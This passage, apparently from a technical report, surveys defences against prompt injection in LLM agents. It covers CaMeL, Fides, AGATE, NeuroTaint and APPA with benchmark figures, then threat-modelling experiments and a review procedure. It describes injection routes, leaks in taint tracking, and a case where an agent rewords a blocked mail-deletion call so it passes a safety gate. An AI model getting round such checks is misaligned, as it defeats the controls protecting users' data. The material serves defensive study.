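Brauchler illustrates this with a customer who wants a raincoat. The quarantined model reads the reviews and returns a product number. The privileged model receives the number but none of the reviews, and prompts the customer to confirm the purchase. Somebody who plants a hostile review might still get the system to recommend the wrong coat, but cannot make it delete the customer's account, because the model that reads the review can't delete anything.

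The office assistant could make a similar mistake with serious consequences. Suppose the user says, "Find the supplier's new address in her latest email and send her the delivery schedule." The privileged model correctly plans to look up an address and send a file. But if an attacker wrote the latest email in the supplier's name, the assistant sends the schedule to the attacker, even though the user requested every step.

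### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds checks on the data to this division of work. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the design. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets which tools to call and how data passes between them. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program and makes the calls.

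The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it runs a policy function that checks the tool, its input values and their records, then allows or denies the call. In the delivery schedule example, the hostile email arrives too late to add a step to the plan. It can still change the address, but a policy can deny a call that would send company files to an address that came from an untrusted email.

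Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. They tried it with the policy checks off, which leaves only the division between planning and reading, and then with the checks on:

| Policy checks | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
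| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The attack counts cover only the runs that finished. The suite has only 16 tasks, so the completion rates have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way.

Fixing the plan in advance stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needs an action that a legitimate plan for the task would never include. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The checks are still worth having, because AgentDojo dates from 2024, before CaMeL existed, and an attacker who knew CaMeL's design would concentrate on the data that the plan passes along.

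Fixing the plan in advance can also fail if the plan lets the text the agent reads determine its actions. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the checks off, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out any instruction in the file, and an injected instruction got through.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program takes the branch that changes the variable. A plan could reveal that a customer's balance is high by leaving a variable unchanged and then sending an email that depends on it, which is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described. CaMeL also retries failed plans in code that it does not track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.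 These leaks would be hard for a stranger to use as long as the privileged model sees only the user's request, but the labels do not prove that data stays secret.

Protecting each agent separately leaves the messages between them unprotected. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested a system in which every agent had its own CaMeL. In each attack that succeeded, a coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to another agent, which treated those instructions as trusted and planned accordingly. The transaction agent in Schneider's customer-service example makes the same mistake. No attack succeeded when instructions and untrusted data travelled through separate channels. Both versions of the system still failed some harmless tasks because the plan was fixed in advance.

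### One request through Fides

In Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, a model called the planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, so it does not need a complete plan at the start. Fides labels every value and hides from the planner any that would make its prompt less trusted.

Suppose the user asks the office assistant, "Summarise this morning's three messages and send the summary to my manager." One message is from a stranger who asks for a contract.

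1. The request enters the prompt. The user wrote it, so the prompt is trusted.
2. The planner asks the mail connector for the three messages.
3. The connector returns them, labelled untrusted. Fides stores their text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the prompt stays trusted.
4. The planner passes the variable to a quarantined model and requests a summary. The quarantined model reads the stranger's message but has no tools. Fides puts its answer in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
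5. The planner requests an email to the manager, with the second variable as the body.
6. Fides fills in the summary and checks the call. The planner chose the tool and the recipient while its prompt was trusted, so the call satisfies the trust rule even though the body is untrusted.
7. The mail connector sends the summary.

The planner never sees the request for the contract. The worst that the stranger can do is spoil the summary.

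The secrecy label is harder to apply. Costa and colleagues suggest using the addresses on an email to determine who may read it. The manager was not on these messages, so a strict secrecy rule would block the summary. A company could make an exception whenever the trust rule holds, on the grounds that the user must have intended the message to go to that recipient. It could also let managers read all of their team's business mail.

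Other requests depend on what the mail contains, such as "If the supplier has asked for the delivery dates, send her the schedule." Here the planner needs information from an untrusted message. Fides can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, and it records this restriction in the answer's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. Someone posing as the supplier might force a "yes", but could not change the recipient or the file.

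There should be a limit on how many such questions the planner can ask. One yes-or-no answer carries one bit, but 20 of them can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to convey a short code.

Costa and colleagues compared Fides with an unprotected agent and with the rule that blocks consequential actions after untrusted text. All three ran on GPT-4o:

| Tasks completed | Unprotected | Actions blocked after untrusted text | Fides with policy checks |
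|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, Fides completed eight percentage points more tasks than the blunter rule. It did worse on travel, where the policy already allowed many of the tools to run after untrusted text and GPT-4o struggled with variables. With o1, a stronger model, the completion rate for travel rose from 41% to 68%.

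The benchmark's attacks succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent. Fides reduced that to 21 with its policy checks off and to zero with them on. The 21 attacks succeeded because the planner was free to open the hidden variables. The zero excludes three results that the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged. These figures are from 2025 and are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how a current model would do.

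Fides can also use far more tokens than CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The two completed similar numbers of tasks, but the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the Fides version used 29.6 times as many. Fides calls the planner at every step with the whole history, whereas CaMeL calls it once.

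### When the model rewords what it reads

CaMeL and Fides keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything, so designers can either match copied text, which misses paraphrase and influence, or label everything, which leads to label creep. Two systems from 2026 show how hard it is to find an approach in between.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that makes two checks before a tool call, neither of which uses a language model. The first check is for permission, which can come only from the operator's settings or from a genuine approval in the host program. A note in the agent's memory saying that the user has already approved all refunds therefore has no effect on this check. An approval covers the exact details of one call and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

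The other check concerns data. AGATE keeps fingerprints of 12-character stretches of the text that the agent reads. When a call would cross a protected boundary, AGATE looks for the same stretches in the outgoing text. This can catch a password disguised as a "deployment check" value, because the characters still match even if the file calls them something else.

Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attack chains, mostly from runs without AGATE, and give no overall detection rate. They examined 12 scenarios involving business tools more closely. On a platform where AGATE could block calls, the agent made the targeted call in two scenarios, and one of those calls was legitimate. On another platform, where AGATE could only record calls, the agent made the targeted call in all 12. The platforms also differ in other ways, so the gap between the results does not measure AGATE's effect.

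The remaining case shows the weakness of matching text. The agent tried to delete mail permanently on the strength of a forged approval, and AGATE refused. The agent then reworded the details of the call, and the new version got through. (The mailbox was simulated.)

AGATE also stopped legitimate work. It issued eight denials across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five blocked the ordinary reuse of text from one file in another, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many tasks failed as a result.

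NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for meaning and influence as well as copied words. It keeps a graph of what the agent has read, saved and retrieved, and stores labels alongside the agent's memories so that they last from one session to the next. When the record of a run reaches a sink, NeuroTaint searches for evidence that a source's content got there:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source's text.
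2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It compares the meaning of the whole source with that of the outgoing text.
4. It compares the outgoing text with separate passages of the source, in case the hostile part is a small piece of a long page.

If all of these fail, it tests whether the source influenced the call. It replaces the source with something neutral, such as a message that a search found nothing, and has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made the call.

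The researchers built a test set called TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content really does reach or influence the sink. They used Fides for comparison:

| | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 harmless scenarios | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 flows in which the source influenced the agent's decision without leaving recognisable text. Most of the flows it missed involved content that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory much later.

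The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fides, which is designed to block risky calls, not to determine afterwards whether content actually moved. Fides also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it was a poor fit for them. In the other 16, it found 108 of 160 real flows, or 68%. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that counts unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

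Even NeuroTaint's 8% false-alarm rate could be a burden. If one in 100 of a company's runs contained a real flow, then in 10,000 runs NeuroTaint would find about 94 of the 100 real flows and raise about 792 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. The proportion may be higher in practice, because some of TaintBench's harmless scenarios are deliberately confusing. Adding a second reviewer also helps, as Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms among the flagged flows and kept 179 of the 187 real ones.

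NeuroTaint is also limited to examining a run after it has finished, which matters most for a company that wants to stop leaks. The office assistant's owner could use it to find which email caused a contract to leak, but not to prevent that leak.

### How far labels spread

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents, without running a language model, to measure how much of a system ends up restricted when software labels everything as a precaution. In the simulation, some tools introduce a sensitive label, and any agent that receives labelled content keeps the label from then on. The researchers counted the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a strict policy might block those.

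Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly than when all messages went through a central coordinator, because the coordinator picks up everyone's labels. In a team of five agents with four sensitive calls out of 20, using a coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the best possible layout. Using more agents also limited the spread, but if every agent can contact every other, a team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links to monitor, which is 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20.

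Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. But even with the best possible layout, some calls that involved nothing sensitive still got the label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

One way to remove unnecessary labels is to work out which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) did this with an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes, and kept the labels on almost all the attacks. This is a good tradeoff for a report that a person will read, but a company might reject it for bank transfers because an attacker could keep trying until a label disappeared.

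*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input, instead of recording only whether the input might have affected it. A policy could then treat a passing mention differently from a copied file. Someone would still have to choose how much information to allow, and small amounts can add up over many messages.

### The cost in usefulness

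Critics can fairly object that strict flow rules make an agent too limited to be worth having. CaMeL's policy checks cut the share of completed banking tasks from about 70% to 37.5%. Garby and colleagues also cite a test of another system, TypeGuard, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where turning on the policies cut completed tasks from 15 out of 21 to eight. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. The rules forbid some things users want an agent to do, such as following a website's instructions for installing a program.

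The objection has become stronger as models have become better at resisting injection. A company may not want to give up half of its agent's work to stop the few attacks that still succeed. That seems reasonable when the agent summarizes newsletters, but when it handles payments or confidential contracts, it makes sense to have a limit that does not depend on the model.

Strict flow rules block less of an agent's work when its tasks are narrower. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see untrusted data before it can choose its tool calls. It does not have to in 95% of the office tasks, compared with about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks. In half of those office tasks, however, a quarantined model has to process some text. The office assistant could therefore do most of its ordinary work under strict rules, if the model plans well with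 hidden values. A company could send the remaining requests to a more restricted agent or back to the user.

**Typed values** let an agent act on untrusted text without reading it freely. When the agent needs to inspect a suspicious document, *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) starts a temporary branch, a copy of the session that can read the document. The copy returns one of a fixed set of answers, and the original session continues with its labels unchanged. The evidence for typed values in Fides is limited because Costa and colleagues left them out of their AgentDojo tests.

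Garby and colleagues used a related method in their agent, Randori. Its planning model can approve a particular use of untrusted data before any such data arrives. If the user asks it to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, the plan can accept the details from that site. Randori first runs the plan in a simulated world, so errors in the plan do not expose it to real untrusted text. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate with the checks on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without the advance approvals, Randori's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

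**Human approval at a few sinks** is the simplest option for the office assistant. The user might confirm messages to outside addresses but not searches, summaries or notes to colleagues who are allowed to see the material. Brauchler warns that the approval screen must match the action. In his example, the user agrees to accept a friend request while the model calls a tool that transfers money. The harness should therefore write the confirmation itself, using the call's actual recipient and contents.

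In APPA, each approval covers one exact call and does not change the session's labels. If the user approves sending a price list to a supplier, the agent cannot use that approval to send the same supplier a contract. APPA also checks the labels that a call would produce before running it. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, because a check of the session's existing labels would not detect the confidential data until the tool had already sent it.

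When APPA blocks a call, it searches for a permitted way to proceed, such as an approval or a branch, and reports it to the agent. Reading more documents cannot unblock the call, because it can only make the session's labels stricter. In tests on simulated office work and other agent tasks, agents using APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The researchers chose the policies and built one of the two test sets, so other companies may find it harder to keep agents both secure and useful. Still, these results and Randori's suggest that much of the usefulness lost to flow rules is lost because there is no safe way to make an exception.

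### What flow rules cannot stop

A flow rule checks where content came from and where it is going, but not whether it is true. In the Fides example, the stranger's message could make the quarantined model leave an urgent complaint out of the summary, or produce no summary at all, and the email to the manager would still satisfy the trust rule. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could require the email's body to be trusted too. The assistant could then never email anyone a summary of a stranger's message.

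Typed values have the same weakness. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a branch under an attacker's influence can return a false answer, as long as it is one of the permitted answers.

Some successful attacks on these systems are of this kind. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tested TACIT, a system that uses a programming language's type system to reject code that would leak data. Garby and colleagues count only one successful attack in its 1,926 trials. In that trial, the user asked for a particular hotel, and somebody had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in that hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. No rule had failed, because the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

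In a more serious case from the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a document and pay what it says, but an attacker has replaced the document with a false demand. Both of Randori's failures were of this type, and so was one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests. A rule that blocks every payment that depends on an untrusted document would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills. The user has let whoever wrote the document decide what to pay, and only somebody who knows what the company owes can tell that the demand is false.

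The office assistant can cause the same kind of loss without a payment tool by showing the user false bank details that a stranger sent for a real supplier. This could happen even if every rule in this section worked correctly. Fides could pass the chat window a label showing that the details came from an untrusted message, and the window could display a warning next to them, but the user would still have to telephone the supplier to check them.

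## What experiments say about the two approaches

The case for following content through a whole agent rests mainly on known attacks and worked examples. It would be stronger if experiments showed that people who work this way find threats that others miss. Few researchers have tested this, and most of those who did had students analyse ordinary software rather than AI agents.

### What a STRIDE team finds and misses

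Microsoft never published figures on how well STRIDE works. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, supplied some in 2015, after observing 57 master's students apply STRIDE per element over three years of a university course. They had no second method to compare it with, but they used three measures that recur in later experiments:

productivity = correct threats ÷ hours worked

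precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + missed threats).

In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for a newspaper company. The average team found about 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. From those averages, precision is 0.81 (21/26) and recall is 0.35 (21/60). The published recall is 0.36 because it averages the teams' separate scores. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

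The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that worked longer did not find more. The students thought the method was fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, up from 14. Productivity fell to 0.5 threats per hour, precision to 0.76 and recall to 0.31. Four teams are too few to establish why, but the larger diagrams probably slowed the teams down.

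How bad a recall of about a third is depends on what counts as a missed threat. The researchers worked out which threats in STRIDE's own catalogue of examples applied to the system, then counted those for which a team had given no example. The score therefore measures how much of the catalogue the students covered. A team could score 100% and still overlook an attack that runs through several components if the catalogue did not contain it.

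Scandariato and colleagues also saw a benefit that these scores don't measure. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams assumed that the system would check who its users were. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and protection for login details in transit. The study had no control group, and people often do better on a second attempt anyway, but this is the kind of improvement a threat model should produce.

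### One component or two

STRIDE per interaction examines each data flow together with the elements at both ends, which is a small step from analysing isolated parts towards analysing whole paths. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested whether this step helps. Tuma's doctoral thesis, *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021), includes the full results.

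The experiment involved 110 master's students in 27 teams. Each team had four hours to draw and analyse a home monitoring system, in which sensors send data to a gateway, which passes it to a cloud service. Fourteen teams used STRIDE per element and 13 used STRIDE per interaction.

Teams that examined components in isolation found 62% of the threats on average, while those that examined interactions found 49% (p = 0.028). This difference in recall was the only significant one among the three measures. Precision was the same, and the gap in productivity could easily have been due to chance.

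Tuma suggests that the instructions for STRIDE per interaction were harder to use and had fewer examples. The teams using it also drew slightly larger diagrams, averaging 42 elements compared with 37. She scored each team against the threats in its own diagram, so teams with larger diagrams had more threats to miss. The result is also a little weaker than it looks from the p-value alone, because there were three outcomes to test and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.05/3 = 0.017.

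In 2022, Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs. The students had about two hours.

| | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |

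This time the teams using STRIDE per interaction did slightly better on both measures, but again neither difference was significant. Because a non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good, Mbaka and Tuma also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. With margins of 0.5 threats per hour and five percentage points of precision, the test could not rule out larger differences. The experiment therefore does not show whether one method is better or whether the two perform about the same.

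One pair of students accounts for most of the gap in productivity. They found ten correct threats in 55 minutes, along with 30 incorrect ones. Without them, the average for STRIDE per interaction drops from 3.57 threats per hour to 2.77, close to the other group's 2.5. The replication did not measure recall, so it could not confirm or overturn the one significant result from 2018.

These experiments provide little evidence about tracing attacks through an agent, because even STRIDE per interaction looks at only one flow at a time. The 2018 result does suggest that if a wider view makes the procedure more complicated, people may miss threats they would have found with a simpler one.

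### Following assets through two car-industry systems

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, came closer in 2021 to comparing components with paths, and they did it with people from industry. They set STRIDE per element against eSTRIDE, a method that some of them had invented. It works like this:

1. The team draws a data flow diagram.
2. It lists the assets, such as a piece of software or a password, and rates how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matter.
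3. It marks where each important asset starts and ends up, and notes any protection already in place.
4. It follows every asset with at least one high rating from start to finish, looking for threats at each component along the way.
5. It skips the STRIDE categories that could not affect a high rating.

Suppose a truck driver uses a phone app to download new software for one of the truck's control units. The software's integrity matters much more than its confidentiality or availability, because a tampered version could be dangerous. The team follows the software from the manufacturer's storage through the app to the truck, looking for ways to tamper with it but skipping information disclosure and denial of service.

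The researchers ran the comparison at two companies. One makes trucks, buses and construction equipment, has over 100,000 employees and does this kind of analysis daily. The other, a smaller and younger company, develops and tests autonomous driving systems. Its participants knew their own system well but little about security. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system, with a day of training and two days of work. The 15 participants included two students who only observed.

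| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Driving company, STRIDE | Driving company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Incorrect threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

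Productivity was about equal, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. At the driving company, the eSTRIDE team found 11 that the STRIDE team missed and overlooked two that the STRIDE team found. The eSTRIDE teams found fewer medium- and low-priority threats, with 22 across both companies compared with the STRIDE teams' 42.

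The eSTRIDE teams did not find the important threats any sooner, partly because they had to prepare a more detailed diagram first. The truck maker's STRIDE team probably did better than the table shows. The researchers counted 15 of its threats as incorrect, 13 of them because the team had written too little for anyone to judge them.

These are the most encouraging figures available for following paths, but following paths may not be what helped, because the eSTRIDE teams also ranked their assets first and left out whole categories of threat. People who have just agreed on which assets matter most will probably find more threats to them, however they then move through the diagram. Testing this would have required another team that ranked the assets and then went through the components one at a time.

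Each company also had only one team for each method, so the results may reflect the people as much as the methods. Scandariato and colleagues observed ten student teams using the same method, and the number of correct threats each team found ranged from eight to 53. The truck maker's eSTRIDE team also had an extra member. The researchers, some of whom had a stake in eSTRIDE, decided which threats were correct and how important each was. They discussed doubtful cases with the companies and acknowledge the risk of bias.

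Even if eSTRIDE's paths did help, they are not the most important ones in an agent. Tuma and colleagues had their teams start from something valuable and follow its intended route. In the office assistant, a contract should travel from the company files to the agent, then to the user's screen (14, 13, 4, 2). A stranger's email is not on that route. A good analyst might think of the email on reaching the agent, but eSTRIDE does not require anyone to start from it and see which tools it could trigger.

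### Systems that include a language model

None of the experiments so far involved a language model. In the email-to-report system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues diagrammed, three of the 10 processes use one. The researchers applied three methods to the AI-supported part of the system and compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models.
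- ADMIn looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a program that uses attack graphs and outside catalogues of AI threats.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
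| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth category, weaknesses in vector databases, did not apply to this system.

For agent builders, the most worrying gap is excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe. Prompt injection causes harm through the actions an agent can take. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI both flagged prompt injection in every AI-supported process, but neither identified a threat about what those processes could do next. A team relying on either would know that hostile text could get in but would still have to work out the consequences.

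Seven members of the company's development team then read a report of the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Because they had not tried the methods themselves, their ratings are better evidence of how useful the findings looked than of how well a working team would do using the methods.

The study covers only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which OWASP categories. They did not include a method that traces untrusted content to actions, so their results are not evidence that such a method would have filled the gaps they found. It is also unclear whether the system is an agent. The researchers call its AI components "LLM agent processes", but workflow software coordinates the steps from email to report.

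In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) had a firmer basis for scoring threat models because they used applications that developers had deliberately built with known flaws. One was VulnBank, a practice banking application with 63 flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support. The researchers gave its diagrams to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and to their own program, ThreMoLIA, in which GPT-5 lists threats using STRIDE and several catalogues of AI threats.

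Microsoft's tool covered 35 of the 53 conventional flaws, about two-thirds, and none of the ten AI flaws in customer support. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 flaws when it had only the diagram. With extra documentation and the merged results of two configurations, it covered 58, including all ten AI flaws.

The difference probably has more to do with the threat information each program had than with its procedure. Microsoft's tool draws on a fixed library of threats, while the program that found more AI flaws had catalogues of AI threats. Adamov and colleagues also did not count false alarms, so a program that listed every imaginable threat would have scored perfectly. GPT-5's training data may have included the applications, although the researchers renamed them to reduce the risk that the model would recognise them.

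*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison on agents. It examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets a shopping agent pay for things on a user's behalf. A signed mandate records the user's permission, and any later change to it can be detected. The researchers used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats, then tested how complete the list was by comparing it with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a program that has a language model apply STRIDE.

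The researchers were checking their own list, not comparing two methods, and a program rather than a team of people applied STRIDE. MAESTRO largely lists threats by layer, so the comparison also does not test analysis by component against analysis by path.

Still, Aviv and colleagues did find threats that depend on how the parts fit together. In one arrangement, the customer's shopping agent and the merchant's agent get their tools from the same MCP server, so whoever controls that server can influence both sides of the sale. In another attack, someone manipulates what the shopping agent reads before the user's permission becomes a mandate, which produces a valid signature for a purchase other than the one the user wanted. The researchers studied every phase of a payment and five ways of deploying the protocol, which suggests that people can find such threats with a layered list if they also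 examine the whole system closely.

### The missing experiment

| Study | System | Is it an agent? | Components against whole paths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | Newspaper publishing | No | No, STRIDE only |
| Tuma and Scandariato; Mbaka and Tuma | Home monitoring | No | No, components against pairs |
| Tuma and colleagues | Truck updates, driving tests | No | Partly, with asset ranking mixed in |
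| Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues | Market reports from emails | Not clearly | No |
| Adamov and colleagues | Cloud and banking practice applications | Not clearly | No |
| Aviv and colleagues | Shopping and payment | Yes | No, STRIDE against MAESTRO |

No published experiment appears to compare teams that list the threats to an agent component by component with teams that trace content through the agent. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that many early assessments list single threats without joining them into paths, but their healthcare studies did not compare the two approaches.

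A good experiment would use several working agents, one of them much like the office assistant. The researchers would plant flaws in each agent and attack it to confirm that the flaws were real. Some flaws would sit in one component, such as a login token that appears in the mail connector's error messages. Others would involve a path through several components, such as an email that gets the agent to put the text of a contract into an image's web address. The agents should also include routes that look dangerous but that a control already blocks, to identify teams that report everything.

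Half the teams would then work through the components and half would trace untrusted content. Within each half, only some teams would rank the assets first, which would separate the two things that eSTRIDE combines. All the teams should have the same diagram, time limit and list of known threats to agents. Otherwise the result might depend on who had the better list, as it probably did with VulnBank.

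The scoring rule could easily determine which approach scores higher. Adamov and colleagues counted a flaw as covered if any threat on the list described the flaw or the condition that made it possible. Under that rule, the single entry "prompt injection, agent" might cover all 12 of the office assistant's disclosure paths. A stricter rule would give credit only to a team that named where the hostile text enters, which private data it reaches and how the data gets out. But that would favour the teams that trace content, because their method has them write those things down.

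A fairer test would compare what the teams do about the threats. Each team would choose a limited number of controls, and the researchers would install them, rerun the attacks, and count how many still worked. They would also check how much of its ordinary work the agent could still do. If teams working component by component stopped as many of the path attacks as teams tracing content, there would be little reason to ask people to learn a second method. If the teams tracing content stopped more of those attacks but left the token in the error messages, there would be good reason to use both methods.

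The main obstacle is the number of teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in recall of δ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

teams for each method, where σ is the standard deviation of the teams' scores. Among the ten teams that Scandariato and colleagues observed, σ was 0.25. To detect a difference of 0.13, the size of the one in the 2018 experiment, researchers would need about 58 teams per method. Even a difference of 0.25 would take about 16. The car-industry study had two.

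The experiment would need fewer teams if every team used both methods, each on a different agent, because each team would serve as its own comparison. Half the teams would have to start with each method, in case the first taught them something useful for the second. Language models, which ThreMoLIA and STRIDE-GPT already use to list threats, could also run both procedures hundreds of times as a cheap pilot. This could show which planted flaws are too easy or too hard to find, but not how engineers perform when they are tired after a hundred questions.

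## Doing both in one review and keeping it current

No experiment has shown whether tracing content through an agent or listing threats by component works better, but a team can do both in one review. For most agents, the team should first trace the content flows, then choose controls, and then list threats by component.

### A working order

For the office assistant, the review would go like this:

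1. Draw the system, with notes on tool descriptions, images, credentials and who can write to each store.
2. Trace untrusted content from the sources to the sinks. This reveals the 12 disclosure paths and shows that strangers can influence all four sinks.
3. Choose which paths to cut, and where. Suppose the team blocks outside images, limits the web fetcher to approved sites and makes the user confirm every message before it goes out. Each control closes four of the 12 paths. The confirmation also gives the user a chance to stop a false payment instruction to the accounts department.
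4. Put the STRIDE questions to the components on which those cuts depend.
5. Put the questions to everything else.
6. If the answers have added anything that text can pass through, trace the flows again.

The three cuts depend on these components:

| Cut | Components it depends on |
|---|---|
| No outside images | Chat window |
| Approved sites only | Web fetcher, the list of approved sites, the flow from the list to the fetcher |
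| User confirms each message | User, chat window, agent (for its harness), mail connector, flows 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11 |

The list of approved sites is a new store with a new flow, so the drawing now raises 111 questions instead of 105. The components in the table account for

1 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 6 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 47 of them,

which leaves 64 for later.

Some of the 47 have answers that would have looked minor, or would not have come up, before the team chose its cuts. If any employee can edit the list of approved sites, somebody may reopen four paths by adding a site that forwards requests, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. The mail connector's token, which leaked through error messages, also matters more than it seemed to, because anyone who holds it can send mail without going through the harness, so the user never sees a confirmation. The confirmation step has also introduced the threat OWASP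 describes as overwhelming the human reviewer, since a stranger might get the assistant to prepare so many drafts that the user stops reading them.

This is the main reason to trace first. A team that starts with the list analyses a design it is about to change, then has to revisit many of its answers. It also has little basis for deciding which questions deserve the most care. If the team runs out of time after 47 questions, it is better off having checked the controls that protect the company's files from strangers. Schneider similarly derives the controls before asking his final "what if" questions, because otherwise there would be nothing for those questions to test.

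Nobody has measured how much work this order saves, and the car-industry comparison gives it only slight support.

A reasonable objection is that tracing relies on the drawing, and asking questions about every component is a good way to find mistakes in it. That is why the order ends with another trace. For example, the log the team added to deal with repudiation records tool results, so it contains text written by strangers. If the company later lets an agent read the log to investigate faults, that agent has a new untrusted source.

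Starting with the list makes more sense for an agent with one tool and trusted input. For example, an assistant might answer warehouse workers' questions from a stock database that only they can edit. It has no entry point for untrusted input and therefore no disclosure paths, so tracing takes a few minutes. Its serious problems are more likely to be a shared password or a missing log. The team should still check that nobody imports product descriptions from suppliers.

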